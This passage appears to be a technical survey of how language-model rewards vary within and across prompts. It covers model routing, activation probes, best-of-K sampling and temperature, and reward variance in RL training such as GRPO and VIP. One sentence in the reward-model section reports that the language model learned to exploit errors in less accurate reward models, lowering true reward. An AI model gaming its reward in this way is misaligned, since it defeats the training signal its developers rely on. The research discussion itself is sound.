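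Shifting the zero point may not be enough to make scores comparable across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) reports a test in which a reward model scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt, so a score of, say, 2 can be outstanding for one prompt and ordinary for another. Some of this variation could reflect real differences between prompts in how widely response quality varies.

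### Choosing between models

An offset that adds the same amount to two models' expected rewards on a prompt doesn't affect which model will do better, because it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. With ridge regression, it also cancels when we subtract the predictions. The fitted weights are a linear function of the training targets. If both regressions use the same training prompts and penalty, subtracting one model's formula from the other's therefore gives the same formula as a regression on the reward differences, which don't contain the offset.

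This is why Hasanaliyev and colleagues also tested their predictions on routing, the task of choosing a model for each prompt. Their router picks the model i with the highest value of

$$\hat r_i(x) - \lambda\, c_i$$

where $\hat r_i(x)$ is the predicted reward, $c_i$ is the model's cost and λ sets how much the user cares about cost. For simplicity, they made cost proportional to the number of parameters. They measured regret, which is the expected reward of the best available model for the prompt minus that of the chosen one.

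A formula can do well on R² and badly on routing, or the reverse. If the same prompts are hard for two models, a formula that predicts only this shared difficulty will have a high R² for both but won't help choose between them.

The team first predicted which of two models would write the higher-scoring response. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss (0.5 is random guessing). Subtracting one model's predicted reward from the other's did about as well as a classifier trained on that pair. The five models form ten pairs, so this approach needs five formulas instead of ten classifiers, and adding a sixth model takes one more formula instead of five more classifiers.

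In the full routing test, no baseline without category labels offered a better trade-off between cost and regret. One of these baselines shuffled the router's choices among the prompts, so it used each model as often as the router did. The router beat this baseline, which shows that it was matching models to particular prompts and not just favouring models that were good overall. Zooter, an existing method that trains one network to predict which model will win, did about equally well. Hasanaliyev and colleagues argue that Zooter works because it implicitly predicts expected rewards.

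A stronger baseline was given each prompt's category and used the model that had done best in that category. The router outperformed this baseline with two of the reward models. With GRM-2B-RM, the baseline had slightly lower regret at one point, but at a higher cost.

The same reward model supplied both the training targets and the final scores in each of these tests. If it has a bias towards one model's style, such as long answers, the router gets credit for exploiting that bias. A further experiment avoids this problem by using MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with rewards of 0 or 1, which also have no arbitrary offset. The pool was Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 235B. The router again beat the ordinary baselines, now including Zooter, and nearly matched the category rule, which picks the best model for each subject. So expected rewards are predictable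 enough to be useful when the score is objective. But because the category rule did slightly better, the test gives little evidence that the formula can distinguish questions within a subject.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) takes a related approach without a reward model. It trains a language model on people's votes between two models' responses. Given a new prompt, the trained model outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every model in the pool, giving a separate leaderboard for each prompt. Here too, only the differences between scores are meaningful. The leaderboard can show which model is likely to do best on a prompt, but not whether all of them will do badly.

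### When the mean is a poor guide

Routing by expected reward assumes that the model with the higher mean will usually write the better response. Within-prompt variance determines how safe that assumption is. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove a bound for rewards that are subgaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every number s,

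$$\mathrm{E}\big[e^{s(r - \mathrm{E}[r])}\big] \le e^{\sigma^2 s^2/2}$$

Suppose model 1 has a higher expected reward than model 0 by Δ. Draw one response from each independently, and let D be the first reward minus the second. The mean of D is Δ, and because the draws are independent, the two bounds multiply:

$$\mathrm{E}\big[e^{-s(D - \Delta)}\big] \le e^{\sigma^2 s^2}$$

Model 1 fails to win when D is zero or less. For any positive s, that is the same as $e^{-sD}$ being at least 1. A positive quantity can't be at least 1 more often than its own average, which is Markov's inequality, so

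$$P(D \le 0) \le \mathrm{E}\big[e^{-sD}\big] \le e^{-s\Delta + \sigma^2 s^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at s = Δ/(2σ²). Substituting that value gives the result:

$$P(\text{model 1 wins}) \ge 1 - e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}$$

The bound covers every distribution that meets the condition, so it is cautious. If the rewards are in fact normal with standard deviation σ, the exact chance of a win is Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 1:

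| σ | Guaranteed win rate | Win rate if rewards are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

A lower bound of 0.22 doesn't help in choosing between two models, because choosing at random would pick the better response half the time. The bound rises above one half only when Δ is more than about 1.67 times σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the model with the higher mean wins more than half the time, but when σ = 1 it still writes the worse response in about one case out of four. Even a router that makes the best possible choice for every prompt can therefore often return a worse response than another model would have written.

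When rewards are skewed, the model with the higher mean reward can lose most comparisons. Hasanaliyev and colleagues mention a model that usually writes poor responses and occasionally an extremely good one. Suppose model A always scores 5, while model B scores 4 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. B has the higher expected reward, 5.6, but A writes the better response 90% of the time. The bound still holds because B's wide range of rewards makes σ large. With σ = 8, half of that range, the bound guarantees B a win rate of only about 0.1%. Someone who reads a single response would probably prefer A, but someone who can generate twenty and keep the best would prefer B.

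When rewards are 0 or 1, the model with the higher expected reward always wins more often than it loses, which isn't guaranteed in general. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the two models' success rates, which are also their expected rewards. Model 1 wins with probability $p_1(1-p_0)$, loses with probability $p_0(1-p_1)$, and otherwise ties. The win probability minus the loss probability is $p_1 - p_0$, which is positive when model 1 has the higher expected reward.

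### Reading the prediction from inside the model

The embedding in the study by Hasanaliyev and colleagues came from a separate model. Other researchers use the internal activations of the model that is about to answer, taken after it has processed the prompt and before it writes the first token. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes, which are simple formulas like the one above, to predict success rates on about 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions. They estimated each success rate from 50 responses for the Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS 20B. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates, along with the results for formulas that saw only the words of the problem or only its length:

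| Model | Activations | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The same activations were much better at predicting how hard human contestants found the problems, with correlations of 0.83–0.87. That measure is less noisy because it comes from many students.

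Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes the model's own chance of success harder to predict from its activations. That's plausible, because more of the outcome then depends on what happens after the prompt, but noise in the target may also contribute. The highest possible correlation with a noisy target is the square root of the R² ceiling. With five responses per problem, this is 0.91 if differences between prompts account for 50% of the variance in reward, and 0.75 if they account for 20%. GPT-OSS's majority-vote accuracy on these problems rose from 60% with low reasoning to 84% with high. As more problems become easy, success rates bunch together near 1, and the variance between prompts can shrink faster than the noise.

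The probes were still good enough for routing. On a set of competition maths problems, always using GPT-OSS with high reasoning got 92.0% right at an estimated cost of $40.00. A router that used the probes to choose among five options got 92.1% right for $12.56, including the cost of running every candidate model on the prompt to get activations. A router with perfect predictions would have got 95.7% right for $6.44, so better predictions could save more.

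The probes transfer unevenly to new kinds of problem. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on competition problems had an AUROC of 0.74 on similar problems but only 0.52 on school maths, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The maximum score a probe can reach is lowest in studies that label each prompt with a single sampled response. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, trains probes on the outcome of one attempt at each of 444 programming tasks. It also removes the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, because length alone predicts success better than chance. Even a probe that estimated every success rate exactly couldn't predict single outcomes perfectly. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the maximum AUROC works out to 0.83 for one sampled attempt, 0.93 for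 a majority vote of five on two-option questions, and 1 for greedy decoding with repeatable arithmetic.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that greedy success was often easier to predict than the result of a majority vote, and they give this lack of noise as a likely reason. Their averages over three maths benchmarks are mixed, though. With Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, the AUROC was 0.84 for greedy decoding and 0.76 for a majority vote of five. The two were almost equal with the 7B version. With an ordinary Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.68 for greedy decoding and 0.85 for the vote.

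It is also possible to predict the spread of the rewards instead of their mean. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, had a model estimate the within-prompt variance of its own rewards during training, in order to choose which prompts to practise on. The model sees three recent prompts with their measured variances, one low, one medium and one high, and then writes a number between 0 and 0.25 for the new prompt. After it has attempted the prompt several times, it receives a reward that depends on how close the estimate was:

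$$1 - \big(4(\hat v - v)\big)^2$$

where $\hat v$ is the predicted variance and v is the measured one. Without the three examples, 88% of the replies contained no usable estimate, because the model tried to solve the problem instead. With 0-or-1 rewards, a predicted variance carries less information than a predicted success rate, because success rates of 10% and 90% give the same variance.

A simpler approach keeps a running estimate of each training prompt's success rate. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) treats this rate as a hidden quantity and updates its probable value as training results come in, which avoids sampling extra responses just to measure difficulty.

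### Predictions at another temperature

Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled every response at T = 1, so their results don't show whether a formula fitted at one temperature works at another. Adjusting every prompt's predicted reward by the same amount wouldn't be enough to correct for a change in temperature, because prompts respond to temperature very differently, as the profiles Orly and colleagues measured showed. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that each problem in its tests had its own best temperature.

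*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether models can write nested expressions as text and recover them correctly. As the temperature T rose from 0 to 1, Phi-4's accuracy on the most deeply nested expressions fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while its accuracy on much shallower ones stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature. A formula fitted to predict accuracy at T = 0 would therefore be roughly right about the shallow expressions at T = 1 but would overestimate accuracy on the deep ones almost threefold.

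Temperature can also change how prompts rank by expected reward. Questions A, B and C from the section on the mean and variance of quality have success rates of 1.00, 0.12 and 0.52 at T = 0.5, and 0.29, 0.14 and 0.56 at T = 1.5. Using the T = 0.5 rates as predictions at T = 1.5 would give an R² below −4 and wrongly rank A as the easiest question, when C is.

Temperature also affects the R² ceiling. In Miller's example of true/false questions, the between-prompt share falls as T rises, so the ceiling for K = 32 drops from 0.98 at T = 0.5 to 0.94 at T = 1 and 0.84 at T = 2. Lower temperatures give less noisy targets, but they don't necessarily make prediction easier. At T = 0, the expected reward jumps from 0 to 1 as the underlying success rate passes one half, so a formula that estimates this rate only approximately will often put a question with a rate near one half on the wrong side of the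 jump.

Few studies test prediction across temperatures. Lugoloobi and colleagues state that their probes are stable across sampling temperatures, but their results compare greedy decoding with only one sampling temperature for each model. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) predicts how much various set-ups gain from extra sampling at T = 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Predictions from a formula fitted to all three temperatures together had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual gains. Formulas fitted at a single temperature reached 0.72 at T = 0.7 and at least 0.90 at the other two. But the method uses statistics of responses that the model has already written, so it can't predict gains from the prompt alone.

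One way to fill this gap would be to give the predictor the temperature as well as the prompt. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) trains a similar predictor on success rates measured by repeated sampling. Its inputs are an embedding of the question, the number of responses and the size of the search. Adding temperature would require measuring success rates at several values of T. A linear predictor would also need terms that multiply T by the features of the prompt. Without them, a change in temperature would shift every prediction by the same amount, which can't describe a case like Phi-4's, where performance drops on deep expressions but not on shallow ones.

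Other researchers predict the best temperature instead of the expected reward. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that can set the temperature once for a whole response or separately for each token. These methods can improve a response without estimating how good it will be, so they don't help a router decide which model to use.

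## When spread within a prompt is useful

Variance among responses to the same prompt is useful when a program can generate several responses and keep the best one, or when a training method compares them. It only adds risk when a router chooses a model by its expected reward, because the router returns just one response.

### Keeping the best of K responses

Best-of-K sampling generates K responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. If the rewards are roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected reward of the returned response is

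$$\mu + \sigma c_K$$

where $c_K$ is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for K = 1, 1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16 and 2.51 for K = 100, so each further gain takes many more responses.

A higher temperature that lowers the mean can still improve the best response. Suppose a cool setting has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.2, and a hot one has μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5:

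| K | Best response, cool | Best response, hot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

The hot setting does better once $c_K$ exceeds the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. Here that ratio is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and $c_K$ first exceeds it at K = 3.

This assumes that the selector ranks responses by their true reward. Usually the selector is a reward model, whose scores only correlate with true reward. If scores and true rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the selected response has an expected true reward of μ + ρσ$c_K$. With ρ = 0.5 at both temperatures, the cool setting is ahead again at K = 4 (1.10 against 1.06), and the hot one leads only at larger K (1.24 against 1.18 at K = 16). With ρ = 0, selection doesn't raise the expected reward, so the cool setting is ahead at every K.

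The correlation may depend on temperature, though. If the reward model's errors are the same size at every temperature, they matter less when the responses differ more. With an error standard deviation of 0.5, ρ is 0.37 for the cool setting and 0.71 for the hot one, and the hot setting still scores higher at K = 4, by 1.16 to 1.08.

Systematic errors in the selector do more damage, because a larger K makes it more likely that at least one response triggers them. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one type of bad response, which makes up 1% of responses. Best-of-K then returns a bad response 4% of the time at K = 4, 15% at K = 16 and 92% at K = 256. If a higher temperature makes that type three times as common, the figure for K = 16 rises to 39%.

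### Choosing a temperature for K attempts

When a program can check the answers, the usual measure is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. For a question with success rate P, pass@K is 1 − (1 − P)^K. If the model gives the same response every time, more attempts do not raise pass@K.

The table shows the average pass@K that Orly and colleagues calculated for Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench, in per cent. As before, it leaves out questions that the model almost never solves.

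| Temperature | K = 1 | K = 16 | K = 256 | K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 26.6 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| 0.3 | 18.6 | 38.0 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 47.5 | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 46.6 | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 27.3 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Equal mix of 16 temperatures | 16.6 | 41.9 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| Best mix | 18.6 | 47.5 | 82.1 | 89.0 |

At T = 1.5, Mistral gets only 5% right in one attempt, but with 512 attempts it does as well as at T = 0.3. The best single temperature is 0.3 for one attempt, 0.8 for 16, 0.9 for 256 and 1.0 for 1,024. Across the four models and three benchmarks, the best temperature was higher for 1,024 attempts than for a single attempt in ten of the twelve cases and the same in the other two. The size of the change varied greatly. On LiveCodeBench, the best temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.3 for Qwen3-8B but stayed at 0.9 for GPT-OSS 20B.

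Different questions have different best temperatures, so one option is to spread the K attempts over several. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) proposed dividing them evenly in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. Using twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy attempt, raised the average share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points over T = 0.6 alone. But they drew 1,024 responses at each temperature, so the mix had about twelve times as many attempts as T = 0.6 alone.

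One of Wu and colleagues' tests does give a single temperature a comparable number of attempts. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, raising the number of attempts (K) from 1,024 to 13,312 at T = 0.7 solved no further problems, while spreading the attempts over several temperatures solved two more of the 30. The extra attempts at T = 0.7 did produce some new correct answers, but Wu and colleagues rejected them because GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and judged them to be guesses. The lack of improvement at T = 0.7 therefore depends partly on GPT-5's judgments.

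They also describe a problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. This is weak evidence that the problem needs a particular temperature, because if the success rate were the same at both, two successes would fall at the same temperature half the time.

Orly and colleagues gave each scheme the same number of attempts, K. They used all questions but one to calculate the best division of the K attempts among the temperatures, then scored that mix on the remaining question. Every fixed temperature fell about 10% behind the mix at some K. But the mix did almost no better than a single temperature chosen separately for each K. In the detailed LiveCodeBench results for GPT-OSS and Mistral, it led by at most about one percentage point, even when the single temperature was also chosen without the question it was scored on.

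The even mix of temperatures did worse than a tuned temperature at most budgets, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't tune. The comparison probably understates how well an even mix can do, because the mix for Mistral included temperatures up to 2, where the model almost never succeeds, while Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2.

According to Orly and colleagues, one reason mixing helps so little is that splitting the attempts halves the number at each temperature. Suppose two questions each have a success rate of 2% at their own best temperature and almost zero at the other's. If 100 attempts are split evenly, each question gets 50 at its best temperature and has a 64% chance of being solved. If a temperature in between gives both questions a rate of 1.5%, using it for all 100 attempts raises that chance to 78%. If the rate in between is only 0.5%, the chance is 39% and splitting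 is better. When success rates are low, splitting is better only if each question's rate at its own best temperature is more than about twice its rate at the compromise. The temperatures that suit real questions of similar difficulty usually overlap too much for that.

The other reason is that temperature matters for only some questions at a given K. With 256 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a question with a success rate of 1 in 10 and almost certainly fail one with a rate of 1 in 100,000. Temperature matters most for questions with a success rate of around 1 in K. This also explains why the best temperature tends to rise with K in cases like Mistral's, where harder questions tend to need more randomness.

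Users therefore need to know their budget more than the difficulty of their questions. To test this, the team chose temperatures using randomly distorted mixtures of easy and hard questions, then scored those temperatures on the original mixture. For fairly large distortions (a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 1 and 2), 99% of the chosen temperatures reduced performance by less than a tenth.

### Giving some prompts more attempts

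K doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. If a prompt has success rate p, the j-th attempt raises the chance of at least one success by

$$p\,(1-p)^{j-1}$$

The best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among prompts is to give each new attempt to the prompt where it most increases the chance of at least one success. For example, with nine attempts and three prompts whose success rates per attempt are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, giving each prompt three attempts would solve 1.69 prompts on average. Choosing the largest increase each time gives two attempts to the first prompt, seven to the second and none to the third, which would solve 1.91 on average.

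Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, built this into a working method. Since nobody knows p in advance, a small predictor estimates it from the model's internal activations on the prompt, or else from a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model. The results depended on the task:

- **Maths:** with an average budget of eight or more responses per prompt, the method matched ordinary best-of-K with 25–50% fewer responses. With smaller budgets, the gains were slight.
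- **Code:** it helped clearly with fewer than eight responses per prompt, but the results were mixed with more.
- **Chat:** it saved 0–10%.

The model failed every attempt at half of the programming problems, compared with 5% of the maths problems. If the predictor estimates a 1% success rate for an impossible problem, the expected gain from another attempt hardly shrinks as attempts fail, so the method keeps assigning it more attempts. With large budgets, this made one version worse than giving every prompt the same K. A more cautious version sorted prompts into bins by predicted difficulty and gave every prompt in a bin the same budget. It beat the uniform split throughout, because impossible problems shared a bin with hard but solvable ones.

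For chat, the rewards are real numbers, and the formula μ + σ$c_K$ may explain why the savings were small. Extra responses help a prompt in proportion to its σ, so if σ is similar for all prompts, giving each prompt the same number of responses is close to the best split. When Damani and colleagues repeated the test with only the prompts in the top and bottom tenths for reward variance, the saving rose to 25–40%.

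The maths figures assume a checker that always recognises a correct answer. In the chat test, as in the routing tests, the same reward model selected the responses and scored them, so its errors don't show up in the results.

### Why training needs responses that differ

Best-of-K sampling leaves the model unchanged, so every new prompt costs K responses again. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that good responses become more likely on the first try. Many current methods also begin by sampling K responses to a prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is among the most common, each response gets an advantage:

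$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

The update then makes tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and tokens in the other responses less likely. If one response out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.38. If four are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong response has an advantage of −1.

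When all K responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt (programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). For rewards of 0 or 1, the probability of such a group is

$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

With K = 8 responses per prompt, the probability that all succeed or all fail is under 0.01 at a success rate of p = 0.5, 0.43 at p = 0.9 and 0.92 at p = 0.99. As success rates approach 1, training therefore spends more and more of its time on responses that don't affect the model. Some methods drop prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail, but if they have to sample the responses to find those prompts, they have already done most of the computation.

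### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Real-valued rewards are rarely exactly equal, but a similar problem arises when they are close together. The gradient, which tells the training program how to change the model's parameters θ, is a covariance:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\ \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)\big)$$

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a small spread in reward forces a small gradient.

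Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a statement about training time. Let V be the reward's within-prompt variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The bound applies to any measure of reward, including the true quality that the reward model is supposed to approximate.

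This result holds whether or not the reward model is right. The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it happens to give one good response a much higher score than the rest, but this second proof covers only a simplified language model that stores a separate logit for every possible response.

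Best-of-K sampling does not have this problem. According to the same paper, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for this method, because picking the top response depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

In the main experiment, the team trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true reward. The others learned from its preferences, using different proportions of responses written by Pythia itself. One more kept the true ranking but had compressed gaps. All were normalised to a common scale:

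| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on Pythia's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Even training with the uncompressed true reward was slower than training with one of its imitations for the first couple of passes through the data. Across all the reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of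 which the team built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly.

High variance does not help if the reward model scores responses inaccurately. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward. With longer training, less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell as the language model learned to exploit their errors.

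The main experiment used RLOO, which compares each reward with the mean of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel a compression that shrank all the reward gaps for a prompt equally, so compressed gaps alone should be less of a handicap with GRPO.

### Sampling more where the variance is high

Training can allocate samples according to how likely each prompt is to produce mixed results. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose a method called VIP that does this before any responses exist. It predicts each prompt's success rate, p, from recent results on similar prompts and uses p(1 − p) to decide how many responses to sample.

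The rule aims to reduce noise in the gradient. For RLOO with rewards of −1 and 1, the paper derives the variance of one prompt's contribution as

$$\frac{4\,\sigma_Z^2\,p(1-p)}{K-1}$$

where $\sigma_Z^2$ measures how much the size of the gradient varies from response to response. The derivation assumes that this size is unrelated to whether the response is correct. Minimising the total over all prompts, with $\sigma_Z$ the same for each, makes K − 1 proportional to the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With 24 responses for three prompts whose success rates are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the rule assigns about 13, 8 and 3.

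The third prompt's three responses will all agree about 97% of the time, but this wastes few responses. A prompt with a success rate of 0.01 would also get three, which is harder to justify because the model may learn something new from a rare success on a hard problem. Nguyen and colleagues compared VIP with a rule based on inverse accuracy. With an average of eight responses per prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 3.4% on AIME 2024 after ordinary RLOO training, 6.8% with the inverse-accuracy rule and 9.7% with VIP.

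That is one of the larger gains. The full comparison has 24 pairs of average scores, covering three models, two training methods, two budgets and two years of AIME. VIP was better in 19 pairs, equal in two and worse in three. All three losses were on AIME 2025, and two involved Llama-3.2-3B, which scored below 1% with either method. For the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, VIP's largest loss was 11 points, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each test has only 30 problems, so a single difference of a few points is weak evidence, but 19 wins out of 24 are harder to attribute to chance. The extra calculation added about 1% to the training time.

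### Temperature during training

Temperature affects how many prompts get a mix of right and wrong responses. Suppose a single token decides between a right and a wrong answer, and the model is right 90% of the time at T = 1. With K = 8 responses per prompt, all the responses agree 91% of the time at T = 0.5, 43% at T = 1 and 19% at T = 1.5. For a question the model usually gets wrong, a higher temperature likewise makes it more likely that at least one response is correct.

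Training also tends to reduce the variety it depends on. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) describes how, under GRPO, the entropy of the model's responses often falls steadily until the model stops exploring alternatives. Sampling at a higher temperature is one way to counter this.

Most work of this kind samples at T = 1, according to *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026). In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, higher temperatures at first gave lower rewards than T = 0.6, as one would expect if they produce more mistakes. The rewards then rose steadily and overtook those at T = 0.6, and scores on AIME 2024 followed the same pattern. The researchers repeated the test late in training, when one might expect a low temperature to work better, and the higher temperatures again gave better results.

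A *Technical Report* (2025) on training models to write code in Q, a specialised programming language, found that temperatures up to 0.8 could help early exploration, but much higher ones made training unstable.

The best temperature may also change as the model trains, so some methods adjust it along the way. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates how likely each sampled response would have been at a range of other temperatures. A response made up mostly of top-ranked tokens is most likely at a low temperature, while one with several surprising tokens is most likely at a higher temperature. The method then favours temperatures at which the good responses were likely and the bad ones weren't. It needs no extra sampling because it reuses responses already generated for training. The paper reports better results on five maths benchmarks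 than with fixed or hand-scheduled temperatures.

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples part of each prompt's group of responses at a low temperature and the rest at a higher one, T = 1.2. The group's mean reward and standard deviation are calculated from all the responses, but only the high-temperature ones are used to update the model. When exploration leads to responses that score above the group's mean, the update reinforces them. The method also concentrates the update on tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two temperatures, on the grounds that a choice the temperature barely affects can't explain the difference in reward.

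The table separates the effects of these steps, using average accuracy on six maths benchmarks in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| GRPO at a higher temperature | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Groups with two temperatures | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| Full method | 69.4 | 70.2 |

Raising the temperature for every response added only 0.5 and 1.1 points, much less than GRPO itself added. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, and going from never solving one AIME problem to always solving it would raise a model's six-benchmark average by 0.56 points. The full method's gains over GRPO, 2.4 and 4.0 points, are less likely to be chance.

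Comparing temperatures on a single prompt is very noisy. With eight responses at each temperature and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 25 percentage points. A true advantage of five points for the higher temperature would be undetectable on one prompt, so the method has to rely on such differences adding up over thousands of prompts.
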